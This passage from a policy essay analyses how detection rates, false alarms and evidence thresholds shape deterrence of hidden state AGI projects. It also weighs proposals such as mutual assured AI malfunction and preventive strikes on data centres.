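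Late detection also makes deterrence harder, because a state caught after it has copied the model keeps the gain. Suppose the chance of detection is still 80%, but half the detections come too late. The state then keeps the gain 60% of the time and pays the penalty 80% of the time. To deter it, the penalty must exceed three quarters of the gain, rather than one quarter.

Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. If honest states risk punishment as well, honesty loses some of its value. With a false alarm rate *f*, and with every alarm leading to the penalty, the condition becomes

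*(d − f) × P > (1 − d) × G*

At 80% detection, a 10% false alarm rate raises the required penalty only from 25% to 29% of the gain, while a 50% rate raises it to 67%.

In these formulas, *d* is the probability of detection that the suspected state believes it faces. An intelligence agency that has secretly penetrated a rival's ministries may be able to find almost anything, but this ability won't deter the rival if the rival doesn't know about it. Revealing it would help the rival fix the weakness in its security. Governments that rely on secret intelligence therefore have to choose between deterring hidden projects and catching them, whereas inspections and chip registers can do both openly.

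### What an alarm means

The probability that an alarm is correct depends largely on the false alarm rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 states in the same position have a hidden project, so the prior is 5%. A search with an 80% detection probability raises the alarm for 40 of those 50. If its false alarm rate is 10%, it also raises the alarm for 95 of the 950 states without one. Of the 135 alarms, only 40, or about 30%, point to a real project.

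An alarm makes a hidden project about six times as likely as before, so ignoring the alarm would be foolish. But a government that treated every such alarm as proof would accuse an innocent state seven times out of ten.

Raising the detection probability from 80% to 99% would increase the 30% chance that an alarm reflects a hidden project to only 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would increase it to 81%. After an alarm, it is therefore usually better to look for innocent explanations than for more sites like the suspected one.

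A second alarm from an independent method with the same error rates would raise the probability from 30% to 77%, and a third would raise it to 96%. Independence matters as much here as it did for misses. If the satellite analysts looked at a building only because an informant had named it, and his story influenced how they read an ambiguous image, the two reports are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

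### Matching the response to the evidence

A 30% probability is too low for some responses and more than enough for others. If *q* is the probability that the project is real, a response makes sense when

*q × benefit if the project is real > (1 − q) × harm if it is not*

and so when *q* is greater than *harm ÷ (harm + benefit)*. The ratios below are invented, but most people would probably put the responses in a similar order.

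| Response | Harm if wrong, compared with benefit if right | Respond when probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| More collection | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Private questions | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Challenge inspection | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Public accusation | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Sanctions | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Force | 50 to 1 | 98% |

Given these ratios, one alarm justifies any response up to a challenge inspection. Two independent alarms would justify an accusation and, just barely, sanctions, but even three would not justify force.

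Milder responses are useful partly because they produce evidence that helps a government decide whether to use the later ones. Suppose a government privately asks all 135 suspected states to explain themselves. Suppose also that four in five of the honest states can do so convincingly, for instance by showing that a suspicious power line feeds a smelter, and that one in four of the guilty states can invent an equally convincing explanation. Among the states that fail to explain, the probability of a project rises from 30% to about 61%. Among those that succeed, it falls to 12%. That is still more than twice the original 5%, so the government should be less suspicious of these states but keep watching them.

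When a government questions a guilty state, it reveals what it has seen. Governments therefore normally collect more intelligence first, which is why British officials watched A. Q. Khan's network for about three years before they moved against it. An AI project may not allow that much time. If a training run has three months left, a government can't take a year to escalate its response step by step. Daley therefore recommends a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, with consequences that the parties have agreed in advance, such as closer inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.

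Stronger responses also need evidence that allies can examine, so even a 95% probability of a hidden project may not be enough for sanctions if it rests on a source the agency can't name.

### Proposals to stop a rival by force

Some American analysts have begun to consider the last line of the table. In *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026), Jacob Stokes imagines a world in which AGI is close or already exists, and recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. He also wants officials to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how Washington would intervene against a Chinese AGI project. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he said at an event about the study that bodies including the Department of Defense and the National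 Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such an intervention.

Possible responses range from espionage to bombing. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. The article also raises the question of how anyone would verify that China had AGI. Stokes concedes that AGI may arrive gradually and without any observable sign. If so, analysts could never be confident that an intelligence requirement such as "China is about to reach AGI" had been met. A requirement based on chips, power and measured performance would be easier to meet, but it would justify force against a capability that might turn out to be harmless.

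Setting the requirement early is sensible even for someone who thinks an attack would be a terrible idea, because officials who have written down that they need three independent sources will find it harder to settle for one in a crisis. But public discussion of bombing also has drawbacks. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper, compares such talk to terrorism and warns that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. If data centres are possible targets, declaring their locations gives an attacker a list of targets. China would then have a reason to conceal sites that break no rule, which would make real hidden projects harder to detect.

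A 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang bases stability on attack or the threat of it. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Delaney summarises their forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, so they will stop that rival with cyberattacks on its data centres or even strikes on its computers and power supply. The threat should deter any state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers.

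MAIM needs no treaty or inspectors, but it depends on detection more heavily than a treaty does. A state must know early that a rival is getting close, and to strike a particular project it must also know where the computers are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. The threat is most believable against large, well-known data centres, and it gives a determined state a strong motive to put its most important work elsewhere. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is sceptical of the whole scheme, which he says starts from the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination.

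That claim affects both calculations above. It increases the gain from cheating, which moves a rival towards the bottom of the deterrence table. It also lowers the threshold for using force. If a government thought that missing a real project would be as bad as starting a war by mistake, the ratio in the last row would fall from 50:1 to 1:1, and a probability of just over 50% would be enough to justify an attack. It would then attack after two independent alarms, and would be wrong nearly a quarter of the time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing threats of this size have sometimes started preventive wars.

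Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and its rival is only trying to preserve a balance. This is a fair answer if the threatened state really is seeking dominance. It doesn't help a government that has one alarm and a 30% probability that the alarm is right, since it would be attacking an innocent state in most such cases.

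Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, start from the same danger but propose a different policy. They trace the danger to the belief that the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and they want states to rely on being resilient enough to withstand a rival getting there first. Stokes lends this some support, arguing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. If resilience cut the gain from a hidden project from ten times the penalty to the same size as the penalty, the detection probability needed for deterrence would fall from 91% to 50%. Stronger computer security and spare industrial capacity might achieve that against a human-level system, but it is much less certain that anything could against a superintelligence.
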